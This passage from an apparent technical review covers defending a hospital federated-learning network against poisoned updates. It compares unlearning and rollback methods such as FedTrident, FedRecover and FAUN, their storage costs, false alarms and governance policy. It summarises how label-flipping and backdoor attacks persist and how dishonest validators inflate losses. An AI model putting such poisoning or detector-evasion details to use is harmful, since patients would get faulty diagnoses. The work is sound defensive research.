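In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than the retraining they are meant to replace, and lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy. Cao and colleagues counted only the clients' work, while Zhao and colleagues measured time, which probably includes the server's calculations. Clients in the Zhao tests also went through their data five times per round, whereas FedRecover's formula describes a single gradient. Zhao and colleagues also had more reason to tune FAUN than its competitors. Still, their results suggest that a federation of twenty hospitals, which are nearly always online, should consider plain retraining first, since reducing clients' work matters more when the clients are phones.

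### Subtracting a label flipper's past updates

The recovery tests above used triggers or attacks on the whole model. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) tested recovery from label flipping in a simulation of 100 vehicles learning to classify road surfaces from camera images. Thirty of the vehicles relabelled a dangerous surface as a safe one, such as water as dry. The server picked 20 of the 100 vehicles in each of 60 rounds.

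FedTrident works in three stages:

- In each round, the server leaves out a suspicious cluster of clients, which it finds from two output rows much as LFighter does. If recall for the attacked category still falls by more than 10 points from the previous round, or the attack success rate rises by more than 10 points, it discards the round.
- Each client has a rating between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.80. It rises by 0.05 when the client's update looks clean. It falls by 0.15 at the first suspicious update, by 0.30 at a second in a row and by 0.45 at a third. The server excludes the client when the rating reaches zero, which takes three suspicious updates in a row from the starting value.
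- After excluding a client, the server subtracts the sum of its accepted past updates, divided by the number of clients per round, from the shared model.

The table shows recall for the attacked category with one of the six networks tested.

| Stage | Friction (water as dry) | Material (gravel as asphalt) | Unevenness (severe as smooth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 72.3% | 82.2% | 67.9% |
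| Plain averaging, attack | 44.9% | 35.5% | 46.7% |
| Leaving out suspicious updates | 61.0% | 72.1% | 63.2% |
| Also excluding clients | 75.0% | 81.3% | 79.9% |
| Also subtracting past updates | 88.0% | 87.5% | 80.2% |

On average over three networks and the three tasks, exclusion added 11.3 points of recall, and subtraction added another 4.8. The final recall was higher than without any attack, so subtraction may overcorrect and make the model too likely to output "water". Overall accuracy hardly changed.

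The 10-point rule would miss the hospital example because recall there falls by half a point per round. Another weakness is that after discarding a round, the published algorithm uses the rejected model's recall as the next reference, so an equally bad model would pass in the following round. A simple fix is to keep the last accepted model's recall as the reference.

### Storage and hidden updates

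The table estimates the storage needed for twenty hospitals, 200 rounds and 27 million parameters at four bytes each.

| Method | What the server stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The shared model every 25 rounds | 0.9 GB |
| FedTrident | One running sum per hospital | 2.2 GB |
| FAUN | Every hospital's last ten updates | 22 GB |
| FedEraser | All updates from every second round | 216 GB |
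| FedRecover | All updates and all shared models | 454 GB |

FAUN uses only the malicious clients' updates, but the server has to keep every client's updates until it has identified the malicious ones. Ten rounds of updates are enough in the example because the attack is still going on at round 150. If an attack stopped before anyone noticed the harm, the server would need a longer record.

None of these sizes is a problem for a hospital federation. For a million phones that each take part in 100 rounds, Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB of storage. Crab reduces storage by keeping only the rounds in which the model changed most and the clients with the most influence on them. A hospital whose updates mostly affect one rare disease might be left out, and the recovered model would then lack its contribution.

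Privacy is the harder problem. Under secure aggregation, the server never receives individual updates, so it can't store them, and only the option in the first row of the table remains possible. Without secure aggregation, the archive of updates contains exactly the data that let an attacker recognise individual patients in Raggio and colleagues' simulation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that storing updates could create an additional risk if someone breaks into the server after training. However, the archive would also let a hospital withdraw its patients' data later, since the server can remove an honest client in the same way as a malicious one.

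Cryptographers are working on the conflict. *EFU* (2025) enforces unlearning with functional encryption, which lets a key holder compute one particular result from encrypted data and learn nothing else. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024) aims to remove a client while keeping updates private. A simpler compromise is to encrypt the stored updates, split the key between two institutions and delete the updates after a fixed period.

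### Waiting for honest training to repair the model

The federation could also suspend the hospital and continue training from round 150. Rolling back to round 100 means repeating 50 rounds, so continuing is faster only if honest training repairs the model in fewer than 50.

That is plausible for a label flip on a common category, since recall in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments usually recovered soon after the attackers left, though not always within 50 rounds. Andreina and colleagues also observed that failures planted early tend to fade within a round or so.

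Harm lasts longer when the honest clients have few similar cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted failures that started near 100% success and then weakened. A failure triggered by striped walls behind cars worked better than one triggered by green cars, probably because the honest clients' own data is closer to green cars, so their updates overwrite that failure. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), planted failures took an average of 53 or 250 rounds, depending on the attack, to settle below a 25% success rate, and one was still above 20% after 919 rounds. Harm to a rare disease category would probably also last longer. If the suspended hospital held 120 of the federation's 200 images of a tumour, only 80 remain to repair the damage.

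Rollback is also quick, because the round 100 model is already saved and hospitals using the current version can switch to it the same day. Rollback also removes failures that the server can't measure. Nobody can confirm that a backdoor has faded without knowing its trigger, but a model from before the attack doesn't contain the backdoor.

### The cost of false alarms

At BaFFLe's false-alarm rate of up to 3%, a federation loses about six of 200 honest rounds, which is tolerable. But if each false alarm triggered a 50-round rollback, six would lose 300 rounds, more than the whole training run. Responses that discard more rounds therefore need stricter triggers. The cumulative-sum test described earlier has about a 5% chance of any false alarm in 200 rounds, so with the same rollback it would lose only about 2.5 rounds on average.

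Dishonest validators can increase these losses. In the earlier example of ten honest validators who each wrongly reject 15% of clean rounds, the federation loses about two rounds in 200 with a quorum of five. If two of the ten always vote to reject, a clean round is lost whenever at least three of the eight honest validators are mistaken. This happens 10.5% of the time, which raises the loss to about 21 rounds in 200. A validator that votes to reject far more often than the others is worth investigating, though its patients may just be unusual.

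Wrongly expelling a hospital can be worse than losing any round. Like LFighter, FedTrident leaves out one of two clusters even when no one is attacking, and an honest specialist centre could fall into that cluster repeatedly. Three times in a row at the start of training would be enough to exclude it. Even without consecutive suspicious rounds, the centre's score would eventually reach zero if more than a quarter of all rounds were suspicious, because each one lowers the score by three times as much as a clean round raises it.

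The server would then subtract the centre's past updates, which would also remove much of what the model learned about the rare disease. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes removing a client from removing a category, after which the model can no longer recognise that category. If one centre holds all the images of a disease, removing the centre also removes the category. Removing an honest centre by mistake would therefore cause the harm the attacker intended.

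For this reason, the federation should suspend the hospital before expelling it, and give it a chance to check its records. If one employee changed the labels, the hospital can correct them and rejoin. The federation can then discard the poisoned updates and still train on the hospital's patient data.

### What a written policy has to settle

A federation should agree on its rules before the first alarm, because the hospital under suspicion will take part in the discussion. The thresholds in FedTrident come close to such a policy, but they are entirely automatic and allow no appeal.

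The policy needs a separate trigger for each response. The server could discard a single round automatically after a failed vote. A rollback could require a cumulative-sum alarm, and expulsion should require evidence from the hospital's own records, such as X-rays whose labels contradict the radiologist's report. The policy should also specify how far to roll back when no one knows when the harm began.

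Withdrawing a model that hospitals are using is urgent. If recall for collapsed lung has fallen from 85% to 45%, the twenty hospitals together miss about 15 more cases every week. One named person, ideally a clinician, should therefore be able to order the withdrawal without waiting for a committee. Expelling the accused hospital is less urgent once it has been suspended, so a panel can decide that after hearing from the hospital, which should not have a vote.

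Users of the deployed model need to know which version is affected, which finding it misses, since when, and what to use in the meantime. Hospitals may also have to re-read X-rays that the faulty version called normal. In the United States, part 806 of the federal device regulations requires manufacturers to report, within ten working days, a correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health. Replacing a poisoned diagnostic model would probably count as one. An older version used in the meantime can have its own faults, so the notice should include that version's recall rate for every finding.

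Finally, the policy has to say what evidence the federation keeps and for how long. That evidence includes the saved models, the per-category counts and votes from every round, and either the updates or, under secure aggregation, whatever signed messages the hospitals sent. Liu and Papadimitratos have clients send their models in a form that they can't later disown. An alarm should stop all routine deletion, since a server that keeps only ten rounds would have nothing from rounds 120 to 140 if the federation notices the harm at round 150. The most important evidence, the original labels and the log of changes to them, stays at the hospital, so the contract has to give an outside auditor access to it.
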